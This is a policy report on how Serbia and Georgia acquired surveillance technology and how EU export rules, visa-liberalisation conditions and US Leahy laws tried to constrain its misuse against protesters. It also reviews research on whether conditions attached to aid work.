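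In early September 2026 the EU said it knew of new claims that the authorities had targeted student activists and opposition politicians with spyware, and that this would be unacceptable if confirmed, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *EU upozorava Srbiju da je špijuniranje političkih protivnika, ako se potvrdi, neprihvatljivo*. Students had led anti-government protests since the deadly collapse of a railway station canopy in Novi Sad in November 2024, and Serbia had called an election for 25 October. More than two years after his roadside stop, Milanov told Krstić in *'Veoma zabrinjavajuće'* (2026) that it was not easy to live in fear and in a "digital prison".

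### Export licences from Bulgaria

Some of the equipment that Serbia may have acquired would have come from inside the EU, which has had rules on such exports since long before the Serbian scandals and strengthened them in 2021. The regulation covers dual-use goods, meaning products with both civilian and military or security uses. It is supposed to work like this for surveillance equipment:

1. The exporter checks a common EU list, which includes interception systems, software for breaking into devices, and IMSI catchers. A company that wants to sell a listed product outside the EU needs a licence from its own government.
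2. That government considers the buyer and the human rights record of the destination. It should refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the product for internal repression.
3. If a surveillance product is not on the list, the exporter must still tell its government when its own checks reveal that the buyer intends to use it for repression or serious rights violations. The government then decides whether to require a licence.
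4. Governments report their decisions to the Commission, which publishes an annual account so that parliaments and the public can see what the EU exports.

National governments make the licensing decisions, and the Commission cannot veto a licence. It can issue guidance and, in principle, take a government that breaks the regulation to court.

Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained Bulgarian licensing records for 2018 to 2023, which show that Circles, a surveillance firm based in Bulgaria, received licences to export to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, the United Arab Emirates and Serbia. Its products include IMSI catchers and software that most likely exploits SS7, the old signalling system that phone networks use to route calls and find subscribers who are travelling. Someone with access to SS7 can pose as a foreign network to request a phone's location or redirect its calls, without touching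 the phone.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that a licence permits an export but does not prove that one took place. The records are good evidence of what Bulgaria was prepared to allow. Human Rights Watch checked the files' metadata and matched their export codes against figures that the Bulgarian ministry had released separately. Circles did not reply to four letters. Bulgaria's economy minister claimed "zero tolerance for abuses", and the Commission answered that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing.

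Human Rights Watch infers from the list of destinations that Bulgaria did little checking. That is reasonable for the Emirates but less so for Serbia. In 2019, for example, an official could have pointed out that Serbia was negotiating to join the EU and that Norway was equipping the same ministry. Candidate status can make a country look safer to a licensing officer than the conduct of its police justifies, so the accession process may have made it easier for Serbia to get the equipment.

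In a longer report the month before, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the annual accounts had become too vague to be useful. It blamed incomplete answers from governments, sweeping claims of trade secrecy and national security, and Commission guidelines that, in its view, had reinterpreted the duty to be transparent. According to Quartz (2026), the Commission told the organisation that only a few companies export such items, so publishing combined data could expose their business. The concern is genuine, but a single licence can also matter a great deal when there are few sellers. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the regulation in September 2026.

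Even strict EU export controls would have covered little of Serbia's equipment. Huawei exports from China, Cellebrite is Israeli, NEC is Japanese and NtechLab is Russian. Griffeye's software comes from Sweden, but the EU's common control list does not include ordinary face recognition, so only the exporter's duty to report would apply.

### Which restraint did what

Domestic campaigners have the best claim to have changed a government decision. They opposed two bills, and the government withdrew both. Vulin himself attributed the 2021 withdrawal to criticism of the cameras. Vučić may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel over cameras before elections the following April, but the government withdrew the second bill in December 2022, when no such vote was in prospect. The withdrawals left live face recognition without legal permission. This seems to have had some effect, since no case of its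 use at a protest has been proven, but the ministry and the bus companies still bought equipment.

Without the commissioner's opinion, the ministry could have argued that its general police powers already covered face recognition, and would have had less need for a bill. But he inspects only what he is shown, so although he found no face recognition at the time of his inspection, the ministry may have installed it elsewhere or later.

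Cellebrite had the most direct control, because its customers need current licences and new ways to get past phone locks. It could withhold these years after the sale, whereas Norway had nothing left to withhold once UNOPS had delivered its donation. But Cellebrite acted only after outsiders had done the forensic work, and the ministry was buying again within two months. Without needing anyone's consent, Amnesty and researchers at Google found a flaw in Android that UFED relied on. Fixing it closed that way into millions of phones in Serbia and elsewhere, though Cellebrite could find another.

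The influence of EU accession is the hardest to isolate. It probably led to the 2018 data protection law, which is the source of much of the commissioner's authority and of the duty to write an impact assessment, whose faults campaigners could then expose. Accession was also the reason for Norway's donation and the EU's fingerprint funding. The European Commission expressed concern when evidence of abuse appeared, and again in July 2026 according to The Geopost's *European Commission concerned about HRW findings on possible misuse of espionage* (2026), but it announced no penalty over the spyware. Membership is years away at best, and a government facing street protests may care more about the next month.

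*Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*, an article in the Belgrade weekly *Vreme*, reports that Serbia should have a law on artificial intelligence by the end of 2026, with much of it taken from the EU's AI Act. The Act bans live face recognition by police, with exceptions that apply only if national law provides for them and a judge or an independent authority approves each use. If Serbia copies both the ban and its exceptions, its police could for the first time have a lawful way to use live face recognition, and would also for the first time need approval to use it.

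## Georgia: safeguards adopted for visa-free travel, and what became of them

The EU offered Georgia visa-free travel to most of Europe, a smaller reward than the membership Serbia is still waiting for, and set clearer conditions for it. In 2013 the European Commission gave Georgia a list of requirements, including biometric passports, better border management and an independent data protection supervisor. Georgia met them all, and visa-free travel began in March 2017. By 2026 Georgia's parliament had abolished the supervisor's office, and police were using street cameras to fine protesters.

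### What the EU asked for

The EU opened visa talks with Georgia in June 2012, and the Commission presented its action plan the following February. The plan had four blocks, on identity documents, borders and migration, public order (which included data protection), and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Commissioner Malmström presents Action Plan on Visa Liberalisation with Georgia*, Georgia had to meet the requirements of each block in two stages. It first had to adopt laws and plans, and then had to show results on the ground, which experts from EU countries visited to check.

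Much of the plan required Georgia to collect more data about people. From July 2014 it issued only passports that met the international biometric standard, and it set a timetable for digitising its civil registers. Good records were also useful to the EU for returning people, as in West Africa. Between March 2011 and August 2015 Georgia accepted 4,587 requests to take people back from EU countries and refused 320, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Accompanying the document Fourth progress report* (2015).

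The Commission published four progress reports:

| Report | Finding on data protection |
| --- | --- |
| November 2013 | A law in force and an inspector in office; full assessment postponed |
| October 2014 | Inspector's powers extended to police data; first phase complete |
| May 2015 | Requirement met |
| December 2015 | Still met, along with every other requirement |

The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree. Georgia hoped they would do so by mid-2016, according to Civil.ge's *European Commission Backs Visa-Free for Georgia*, but they did not agree until 2017.

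Georgia's data protection law had been in force since May 2012, a month before the visa talks opened, so the action plan did not produce it (European Commission, 2013). The plan more plausibly led to the amendments of 1 August 2014, which gave the data protection inspector authority over police data and, from that November, over private companies. The amendments also made the inspector's office more independent, according to the European Commission's *Second Progress Report on the implementation by Georgia of the Action Plan* (2014). Georgia passed them before the Commission had finished its first-phase assessment, when a gap in police supervision could have delayed visa-free travel. The inspector had also asked experts to look for improvements to the law, so the change had a supporter inside Georgia.

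### What the inspector could do

The Personal Data Protection Inspector could examine any organisation's handling of data, after a complaint or on her own initiative. She could order it to change its practice, delete data or stop processing it, and she could impose fines. If an organisation ignored her, she could go to court. Parliament, not the government, chose the inspector, and the law limited the grounds for removing her.

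The office grew quickly under EU monitoring. Its budget rose from 600,000 lari in 2014 to 2.2 million (about €950,000) in 2015, and its staff from 15 to 26, with 14 more due to join. By spring 2015 the inspector had carried out 18 inspections, ten of them in the public sector, ordered an end to data processing in 20 cases and imposed fines in four. This suggests an active regulator, but the totals do not separate the police from other public bodies, so they do not show how often she challenged the interior ministry.

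The European Commission judged the requirement met in its *Third progress report on Georgia’s implementation of the action plan* (2015). The report cites the regulator's staff, funding and training courses as evidence, and elsewhere praises the "sophisticated equipment" available to Georgian investigators. By then the interior ministry had owned face recognition software for about two years.

In 2019 the office became the State Inspector's Service and also began investigating crimes by officials, so it could now both inspect a police database and open a criminal case against an officer who had misused it. Londa Toloraia, whom Parliament appointed that July to lead it for six years, later said that the police deliberately kept camera records in disorder. She said recordings existed when they suited the ministry and tended to be missing when an officer's conduct was in question. She made this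 accusation after losing her job, but few people had been in a better position to check.

### Abolition in two days

On 30 December 2021 Parliament voted 81 to 7 to abolish the State Inspector's Service. The ruling party, Georgian Dream, had put the bill through all three readings in two days, according to Civil.ge's *Georgian Dream Abolishes State Inspector’s Service*. From March 2022 a Special Investigation Service would investigate officials, and a Personal Data Protection Service would oversee data protection.

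According to JAMnews' *Not a reform, but punishment for independence*, Toloraia called the decision a punishment for independence. In one of its last public statements, her service had asked the government to meet a demand by Mikheil Saakashvili, the jailed former president and an old enemy of the ruling party. Agenda.ge's *Parliament approves bill to replace State Inspector's Service with two new agencies* reported the reply of ruling-party MPs, who said that the 120 employees would keep their jobs and that Georgia would continue building independent institutions.

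The two functions could reasonably be separated, since a regulator that advises the police on data protection may find it awkward to prosecute them. But this does not explain why Parliament acted so hastily, or why the inspector had to leave more than three years early. Abolishing the office allowed Parliament to remove the inspector without finding a legal ground for dismissal.

Criticism from abroad had a small effect. The American ambassador, Kelly Degnan, was particularly concerned about the dismissal of staff, according to JAMnews' *Two committees of Georgian parliament supported abolition of State Inspector Service*. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner made the same objection in a statement, *The Georgian Parliament should reject draft legislation*. The day before the final vote, Georgian Dream agreed to transfer the staff, but not Toloraia or her deputies. The president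 signed the law in January 2022.

The EU did not withdraw visa-free travel. In June 2022, the Commission listed what Georgia had to do to become a candidate for membership, including funding the two new bodies properly and ensuring their independence. Georgia became a candidate in December 2023.

### What happened to the two successors

The Special Investigation Service lasted a little over three years. In April 2025, Britain imposed financial sanctions on its head, Koka Katsitadze, for wilfully or negligently failing in his duties, according to JAMnews' *Georgia to scrap police abuse watchdog*. When the service announced its closure that year, no police officer faced charges for targeting protesters, according to Civil.ge's *Special Investigation Service to Fold Into Prosecutor’s Office*. Prosecutors took over its cases on 1 July 2025. A year earlier, the Council of Europe had asked Georgia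 to make the service more independent of prosecutors, as the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association (GYLA) pointed out.

The Personal Data Protection Service operated for exactly four years. In December 2025 Parliament voted by 78 to 1 to close it from 2 March 2026 and give its work to the State Audit Office, according to the Parliament of Georgia's *The Anti-Corruption Bureau and the Personal Data Protection Service to be annulled* (2025). The data protection law remains in force and now names the Audit Office.

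Foreigners had asked for both bodies, and the government used that as an argument for closing them. Davit Matikashvili said of the investigation service that there had been "an imposed notion" that Georgia needed such an agency, and that prosecutors were simply regaining their own work (InterPressNews, *Davit Matikashvili on the Special Investigation Service*). The speaker of Parliament, Shalva Papuashvili, said institutions had long existed in a "fragmented or externally imposed form" and that merging them would make better use of state resources, according to Civil.ge's *Anti-Corruption Bureau to Be Abolished in 2026*.

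According to 1TV's *SAO to assume functions of Personal Data Protection Service*, Papuashvili also argued that the Audit Office, as a constitutional body, was more independent than the service it replaced. This is a serious argument in principle, because the constitution is harder to change than an ordinary law. But the Audit Office took over the Anti-Corruption Bureau's work on the same day, so it must now divide its attention among data protection, corruption cases and audits.

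### Fining protesters by camera

Mass protests began in Tbilisi after the disputed election of October 2024 and grew after the prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, suspended Georgia's bid for EU membership until 2028. Police used water cannon and rubber bullets, and Georgia's Public Defender recorded 282 cases of physical abuse, but the protests continued.

The government then raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari, more than two months' average pay, and banned face coverings at protests. In December 2024 it emerged that the interior ministry's emergency centre, known as 112, had bought 30 Chinese-made cameras. The manufacturer says they can estimate a person's age, gender and emotions, and recognise a face behind a medical mask. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian rights group, says the ministry has since fined thousands of people based on video from 112.

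*Seen and Silenced* (2026), an investigation published by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group that studies automated decision-making, describes the case of Nino, a lecturer in her forties. In March 2025 a court official told her she was charged with blocking a road two and a half months earlier. The video shown in court showed her trying to cross the road while others approached from the opposite side. She never received the ticket for her 5,000-lari fine, and five months later she found her bank accounts frozen.

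Estimates of the total in fines vary widely. GYLA counted at least 2 million lari by March 2025, equivalent to 400 fines at the new rate. The opposition party For Georgia estimated more than $6.5 million for January alone, according to The News' *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines*. That would be roughly 3,600 fines, which is closer to the Social Justice Center's "thousands". Official data cannot settle the question because the ministry does not say how many of the people penalised were protesters. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia repressive laws effectively criminalize peaceful protests* (2025) found that the authorities penalised 6,725 people for disobeying police and 4,444 for petty hooliganism in 2024 and the first nine months of 2025.

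The ministry's face recognition software is Polyface, made by Papilon, the Russian company that also supplied Serbia's fingerprint system. From tender documents, the company's own documentation and leaked camera footage, AlgorithmWatch identified three ways in which police can use it:

- The software scans a live picture, holds each face long enough to capture a usable image, and moves on to the next.
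- An officer points a camera at someone, zooms in and searches for the face in a database.
- The software raises an alert when a camera picks up someone on a watchlist.

The police can search photographs in the civil registry, so they can look for almost any adult, not only people with a criminal record. In Uganda, officers had to load a register photograph into the camera system for each person they wanted to find. If Polyface performed like the software tested in London and Cardiff at its stricter setting, about one in 25 searches of four million photographs would bring up a stranger. An officer should notice most such errors, but a person fined months later may struggle to prove where she was.

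There is strong evidence that police had these tools, but only circumstantial evidence that software made any particular match. A defence lawyer recalls that a prosecutor in one trial let slip that the state used artificial intelligence, before a colleague told her to be quiet. GYLA found court footage from January 2025 in which a camera followed one protester live along Rustaveli Avenue, the street outside parliament, according to InterPressNews' *GYLA*. The tracking was deliberate, but an officer could also have done it by hand.

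AlgorithmWatch says the cameras frightened people away from the protests, which force had not done. Several of its interviewees stopped going, or stopped chanting and carrying posters. But the government was also seizing the funds that paid people's fines and threatening protesters with jail, so the cameras' effect is hard to isolate. In June 2026 hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, were still gathering every evening.

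### What the law and the regulator did about it

Georgia's data protection law exempts data that the police process to prevent or investigate crime, but it covers data they process for lesser, administrative offences. In early 2025 blocking a road was an administrative offence, so the police needed a specific legal ground to use biometric data against protesters. Parliament provided one on 6 February 2025 by allowing officers to photograph people, take their fingerprints and record their voices to identify who had committed such an offence.

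The Social Justice Center argues that a legal ground is not enough, because the law also requires the police to process no more data than they need. Officers at a protest can ask people for their papers and fine them on the spot. The police could answer that checking papers in a hostile crowd may start a fight. The ministry instead says it fines people only when there are too few demonstrators to justify blocking the road, which explains the fines but not the use of face recognition.

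The European Court of Human Rights has already ruled against a similar practice. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found that Moscow police had violated a man's right to private life by using face recognition to find and arrest him after a peaceful solo demonstration on the metro. His offence was administrative and threatened nobody. Georgia is under the court's jurisdiction, so people fined there can apply to the court once they have exhausted the Georgian courts, though that may take years.

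The data protection regulator did little. After cameras appeared at a Georgian Dream rally in October 2024, the Social Justice Center asked it to investigate them. Nearly four months later, the regulator replied that it had not opened a case, because the cameras had gone. In March 2025 it announced an inspection of how 112 processed biometric data from the cameras on Rustaveli Avenue, according to InterPressNews' *Personal data protection service*. The law set no deadline for this inspection because the regulator had started it on its own initiative. A complaint from someone whose data the police had used would have required an answer within three months. The regulator appears to have issued no finding before Parliament closed it.

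AlgorithmWatch reports that Georgia made blocking a road a criminal offence in 2025, so more of the camera searches probably now fall outside the data protection law, regardless of who supervises that law.

### Who paid for the equipment

| Equipment | Supplier | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face recognition at the airport and border posts, 2023 | NEC | An EU-funded programme |
| Database for analysing migration, from 2015 | Chosen by tender | The EU and Georgia |
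| Polyface, since 2013 | Papilon | The interior ministry |
| 30 cameras, December 2024 | A Chinese manufacturer | The 112 centre |
| Most other street cameras | Hikvision and Dahua | Mostly Georgian state agencies |

The first and last rows come from Biometric Update's *Georgia's surveillance cameras under scrutiny amid anti-government protests*, which reports more than 4,300 "smart" cameras on Georgia's streets. Officially, only the EU-funded border system recognises faces, and no published source connects that system to the fines. The ministry chose the protest equipment itself on the open market, so no donor had a contract that would let it object.

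The ministry signed its first contract for Polyface in 2013, the year Georgia appointed its first data protection inspector, so it did not buy the software in response to the protests. It has upgraded Polyface five times since. The 2018 contract provided for Russian staff to train the operators. The latest contract, from October 2024, made the licence permanent and removed a limit of 30 simultaneous users.

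Western help contributed to this system indirectly. The EU's requirements led Georgia to modernise its passports and civil registers, and the police search the registry's photographs. A state that issues identity cards would have these photographs anyway, so the EU's share of the blame is small. But the government kept the databases the action plan had encouraged and abolished the regulator that went with them.

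The Russian software carries a further risk, because Russian law can oblige Papilon to help the security services. Eto Buziashvili, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that an enemy with access to such an archive could map a country's officials and activists. As a precedent, Buziashvili cites the Taliban, who captured biometric systems that the United States had built in Afghanistan and used them to find Afghans who had worked with the Americans. Nobody has shown that Russia has obtained Georgian data.

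The purchases are continuing. In July 2025 the 112 centre opened a 3.2-million-lari tender for software to read number plates nationwide in real time, with accuracy of at least 90 per cent (Razmadze (2025), in *Georgia’s 112 center seeks provider for new license plate recognition system*). In July 2026 the minister who coordinates the police, Mamuka Mdinaradze, said the government would try to install face recognition cameras "throughout the country" to prevent crime and protect the public (Kokaia (2026), in *Mdinaradze*).

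### Ukraine and Moldova

Ukraine and Moldova had to meet similar requirements for visa-free travel, which Moldova got in 2014 and Ukraine in 2017. Ukraine was slower than Georgia. It received its action plan in 2010 and was on its fifth progress report when Georgia was on its third, according to Civil.ge's *Georgia and Ukraine Standing in Implementing Visa Liberalisation Action Plans*. Ukraine made its parliamentary ombudsman responsible for data protection. The constitution establishes that post, so a government cannot abolish it with a bill passed in two days. Parliament can still remove the person who holds it, and dismissed the ombudsman in 2022. The bigger difference from Georgia is probably that Ukraine and Moldova still want to join the EU, so the EU can still withhold something they want, while Georgia's government has put its own bid on hold.

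### How the EU and the United States responded

Western governments took firmer action from 2024, for other reasons. That July, the United States paused more than $95 million in aid to Georgia's government after Parliament passed a law requiring many foreign-funded organisations to register as serving foreign interests. The EU froze €30 million meant for the armed forces. In December the United States imposed sanctions on the interior minister, Vakhtang Gomelauri, over violence against protesters and journalists, not over the cameras his ministry ran. Britain's action against Katsitadze came closest to addressing police oversight, but it concerned his failure to investigate abuses, not data.

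In January 2025 the EU began to withdraw visa-free travel from Georgian diplomats and officials in response to the crackdown. EU rules also allow it to suspend visa-free travel for a whole country that no longer meets the original requirements. One of these was a working data protection supervisor, so abolishing the regulator would have been a direct ground for suspension. The EU instead cited violence and democratic decline, and none of the measures it announced was a response to face recognition.

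Suspending visa-free travel for everyone would also punish the protesters, many of whom took to the streets because they wanted Georgia in the EU, so the threat is hard to carry out. In November 2026 the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, nevertheless said a full suspension was possible because of Georgia's retreat from democracy, and that ministers would discuss the next steps in January, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. A month later the Commission was preparing a narrower measure that would extend the restrictions on officials until 2029, according to Euronews' *EU to extend visa restrictions on Georgian officials until 2029* (2026).

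## Research on whether conditions attached to security aid work

Georgia and Serbia both changed their data protection laws while the EU was offering them incentives, but one country's history alone cannot show what its government would have done without the offer. Researchers try to estimate this by comparing countries, or districts within one country, that received different amounts of aid or faced different conditions. Little of this work concerns surveillance equipment. Congress wrote the best-known American condition on security aid in the 1990s to address killings and torture by soldiers and police.

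### The Leahy laws

Two American laws take their name from Patrick Leahy, the Vermont senator who sponsored the first version. One covers aid under the main acts on foreign assistance and arms exports, and the other covers aid from the Defense Department. Both forbid the government to help a unit of a foreign security force if it has credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights. Officials check candidates before the aid goes out, which they call Leahy vetting. Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) explains how the government reads the main terms:

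| Term | How the government reads it |
| --- | --- |
| Security forces | Bodies with a state's authority to use force, including to search, detain or arrest people; usually the military and police |
| Gross violation | Mainly torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance, and rape by officials |
| Credible information | Information reliable enough to base a decision on, which is a low standard of evidence |
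| Assistance | Training, equipment and other help that American public money pays for, but not sales |
| Exception | Aid may resume if the foreign government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice |

The Defense Department can also waive its ban in extraordinary circumstances. The State Department cannot.

The laws target individual units partly because an older rule covering whole countries proved unusable. Since the 1970s, American law has forbidden security aid to any government with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations. No administration has ever complied, according to *The “Leahy Law” Prohibiting US Assistance to Human Rights Abusers*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official who took charge of vetting in 2013. Banning aid to one police battalion does much less damage to American diplomacy than banning aid to Egypt, so diplomats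 are more likely to do it.

The essay also describes how officials got around the narrower rule. Those who wanted to train someone could usually find fault with the damaging information or its source. Embassies sometimes listed candidates under a temporary posting such as "Training Center", which hid the unit they came from. The State Department applied the law to most training, but not to intelligence sharing, joint exercises or direct technical assistance.

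Those exclusions cover much of what a biometric partnership involves. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Leahy laws also do not apply to aid that departments other than Defense provide under other laws. The American biometric programme BITMAP appears to fall outside them for this reason, because ICE runs it and pays the contractor.

### How often vetting stops aid

In the 2024 fiscal year the State Department completed 227,571 vetting cases and rejected 96 of them over gross human rights violations, according to NepYork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting*. It suspended another 1,383 for further checks, so fewer than one case in 150 was rejected or suspended.

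A low rate could mean that embassies have learned not to propose notorious units, or that the vetting is lenient. The published lists of banned units do not settle the question. *Transparency in the Leahy Laws*, an analysis by Keith and Uppal for the American campaign group Human Rights First, reports that the State Department had publicly named 113 units by May 2025, while former officials spoke of thousands that could not receive aid. Part of the gap comes from suspended units, which the department does not have to disclose.

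The public lists of barred units include many local police stations in Central America and the Caribbean, but few units from the largest recipients of American aid. Keith and Uppal report that the United States had barred eleven units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel. *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers* (McBrien 2026) describes a backlog of more than 12 years in reviewing allegations against Israeli units. In *Inspector General Report Shows State Department’s Unlawful “Israel Exception”*, Blaha (2026), a former State Department official, argues that this treatment breaks the law. Whether or not it does, a government that is important enough to Washington has little reason to fear the ban.

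There is also little sign that the laws have led governments to punish abusers. Before 2014 neither department had told Congress that a country had held those responsible to account and could receive aid again. In El Salvador a police unit with documented killings kept its American support until the government disbanded it in 2018. Several of its officers then joined a new unit, which later also received American support.

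### Why a rule about units misses shared software

Suppose a donor gives a national police force a face recognition server. An analyst uploads a photograph of a protest organiser, a camera finds her, officers from a second unit arrest her, and officers from a third torture her. The Leahy laws would bar aid to the third unit. The State Department has not extended the ban to people who knew of a violation and did nothing, so the analyst's unit could remain eligible, and the server would keep running for the whole force. If the police only fined the organiser, or frightened her into staying at home, no unit would lose aid.

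Vetting also happens before delivery, and GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) notes that the Leahy laws do not require monitoring of equipment afterwards. A police computing department may pass vetting easily because its staff never arrest anyone.

American Jeeps caused a similar problem in Guatemala. Between 2013 and 2018 the United States delivered 220 of them to task forces of counter-narcotics police, soldiers, customs officers and prosecutors' staff. According to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), the Defense Department concluded that in one case the Guatemalans had used them to intimidate American embassy officials. Washington Examiner's *Guatemala used Defense Department-provided jeeps to intimidate US Embassy, GAO finds* reported that the department had no authority to take the misused Jeeps back. It could only hold on to undelivered vehicles and ask Guatemala to transfer the others to the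 army. Thirty-eight Jeeps stayed in storage, according to The Hill's *Guatemala used US-sourced jeeps to ‘intimidate’ US Embassy*. A donor can count Jeeps but would struggle to find every police station with a login to a shared database.

A 2022 amendment is better suited to software. When the United States cannot identify in advance which units will receive aid, the recipient government must agree in writing not to pass it to any unit on an American list. For a police database, this could mean denying accounts to those units. The donor would still need a record of who logs in, and only gross violations of human rights would put a unit on the list.

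Congress has also passed provisions against aiding units that use excessive force to repress peaceful expression or assembly. These would cover more of what police did in Kampala and Tbilisi, but still only cases involving force. It is unclear how the government applies them.

### Does military aid increase repression?

Dube and Naidu (2015), in *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots*, studied American military aid to Colombia, which grew sharply after 2000. They compared districts with and without army bases as total aid rose and fell. When aid rose, attacks by right-wing paramilitary groups increased more in districts with bases, but guerrilla attacks did not. Voter turnout also fell more near the bases.

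Comparing districts with and without bases is a good design, because anything that made the whole country more violent would have affected both. However, bases are not placed at random, and Colombia was at war. Paramilitaries often colluded with the army, so the likely explanation is that some of the benefit reached armed men whom no American official had vetted. Police can similarly pass data to an intelligence agency or a ruling party, even if no weapons are transferred.

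The result does not apply directly to cameras, which may help police make careful arrests as well as abusive ones. It also does not measure the effect of a condition. Aid to Colombia was already subject to the Leahy rule in those years, but the comparison cannot show how much worse the violence would have been without the rule.

### Does Chinese money weaken conditions?

Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, compared the number of conditions on World Bank loans to 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 with the aid those countries received from China. He found 15 per cent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. In a 2015 draft, he reported that aid from established Western donors rarely changed the number of conditions and raised it when it did. He concluded there that the Bank was easing its terms to stay competitive.

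In *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, Maroof distinguished prior actions from benchmarks, which a simple count mixes together. Prior actions are legal conditions that decide whether the Bank pays out, as in Nigeria, while benchmarks only describe a project's contents and progress. She too concluded that China was challenging how the Bank gives aid in Africa. The political scientists Clark and Dolan (2020), by contrast, found that Chinese aid had no effect on how strict the Bank's conditions were.

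The World Bank was reducing its conditions overall in the 2000s, just as Chinese lending took off, so any estimate of that lending's effect on conditions depends on separating the two trends. Counting conditions also doesn't distinguish them by subject. If the Bank dropped three conditions on tariffs and kept one on data protection, citizens would lose no privacy protection. That is roughly what happened in Nigeria, where the lenders kept requiring a privacy law while the government was borrowing from China for an electronic border system.

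### When EU conditions succeed

The standard account of EU conditions comes from the political scientists Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, who studied the candidate countries of Central and Eastern Europe. They argue that a government weighs the reward against what compliance would cost it at home. It is more likely to comply when:

- the EU states clearly what it wants;
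- the reward is large and not too distant;
- the government believes both that the EU will pay if it complies and that the EU will refuse if it does not;
- few powerful people at home would lose from the change.

Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, tested statistically whether EU conditions promoted democracy in 36 countries in Eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004. Countries became more democratic when the EU offered membership in return for political reform, even after allowing for economic development and contact with the outside world. Lesser rewards, such as partnership agreements, had no reliable effect. The EU may have offered membership mainly to countries already likely to reform, in which case the estimate overstates the offer's effect.

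Georgia fits the theory better than it fits the statistics. Visa-free travel was a small reward, but the requirements were clear, the EU could plainly withhold it, and a data protection inspector was easy for the government to accept in 2014. Once the EU had granted visa-free travel, and protests had made an independent inspector inconvenient, the government had more to gain from removing the inspector than from keeping one. In Serbia, EU membership is distant, and any limit on surveillance would restrict the interior ministry's own work.

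The credibility of aid conditions also depends on the donor's other decisions. Naharnet's *US strips millions in military aid from Europe and Mideast* (2026) reported that the State Department told Congress in September 2026 it would move $52 million in military financing from four countries, including Tunisia and Iraq, to four in Latin America, including Ecuador. The article described the money as support for conservative-leaning governments. A government that can lose aid regardless of how its police behave has less reason to restrain them to keep it.

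### The substitution argument

Opponents of conditions often argue that they only hand the market to China. The argument has four premises:

1. Conditions on surveillance cost recipients enough to make them look elsewhere.
2. Another supplier offers comparable equipment without the conditions.
3. Recipients therefore switch.
4. A donor that supplied the equipment without conditions would have had some influence over its use.

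If all four are true, a donor that attaches conditions loses influence and protects nobody.

Many recipients have accepted conditions. Nigeria passed its law, and Serbia promised Norway better information security within eight months. Stronger evidence is that governments keep signing biometric agreements with the Department of Homeland Security despite its logging rules. They may comply because the conditions impose little burden. Requiring police to get a judge's approval for each search would burden them more, and there is little evidence on how recipients would react, because donors have rarely tried it.

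Governments that lose aid for street cameras can usually turn to Chinese firms, which sell them almost everywhere, often with loans from state banks. Phone extraction tools are harder to replace. After Cellebrite suspended customers in Serbia, a ministry there bought more Cellebrite licences, which suggests that it did not consider other products as good. Only the United States can offer searches of American watchlists.

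There is little direct evidence on whether governments switch suppliers when one refuses to sell to them. The trade data of Beraja and colleagues are too imprecise to show whether China's lead among less democratic buyers grew, as one might expect, after Microsoft restricted face recognition sales in 2018. Governments also tend to buy from both sides at once, as Nigeria did, so a refusal by one supplier changes only part of what they own.

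A clearer case of switching was between two American companies and involved no aid. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. The next month Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The newspaper's sources said Unit 8200 had planned to move the data to Amazon.

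The last premise, that aid gives the donor influence, is the weakest. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011) found in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* that countries receiving more American military aid from 1990 to 2004 generally cooperated less with the United States. Washington may give difficult governments more aid because it needs them, so the aid did not necessarily cause the lower cooperation. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that supplying equipment buys obedience, as is Guatemala's use of donated Jeeps against the donor's own embassy.

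Delivering aid gives a donor influence only if someone notices misuse and responds. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations of the terms of American transfers as of February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had decided whether most of the others were reportable.

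The argument also leaves out a reason for conditions other than influence. Supporters of the Leahy laws want to dissociate the United States from abusive forces as well as change them. A donor can reasonably refuse to pay for a torturer's equipment even if it expects someone else to pay for it.

The argument is probably right that refusing ordinary cameras to a government with good credit will not keep cameras off its streets. It is much less convincing for specialised tools that few companies make, and for access to a donor's own data.

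### Why surveillance tools may need different conditions

Some people conclude the opposite, that conditions matter more for surveillance tools than for other equipment, partly because police can reuse software at almost no cost. Every station on a network can use the same face search, and officers can change whom it looks for without buying anything, whereas a rifle arms only one officer at a time.

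Recipients can also renew licences commercially, as Serbia did after Norway's donation, so the tools can stay in use after the donor's involvement ends. Misuse is also hard to detect, because people seldom know that an officer has searched for their face, whereas they know when an officer has beaten them and may complain.

These features are good reasons to distrust a promise made once, at delivery, or a suspension clause that depends on complaints. They do not show that stricter conditions would work, because secrecy also hides violations from the donor. A useful condition has to keep operating after the sale and produce evidence without relying on the victim. Software depends on its maker, which allows this in ways that would not work for a rifle.

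### Licence expiry

A supplier can license a program for a year at a time. The licence file contains an end date and a digital signature that the buyer cannot forge. The program checks both when it starts and will not run after the end date. Someone could set back the clock on an offline computer, so suppliers may add a physical key or require the program to contact them regularly. A donor could pay for each year only after seeing evidence of lawful use.

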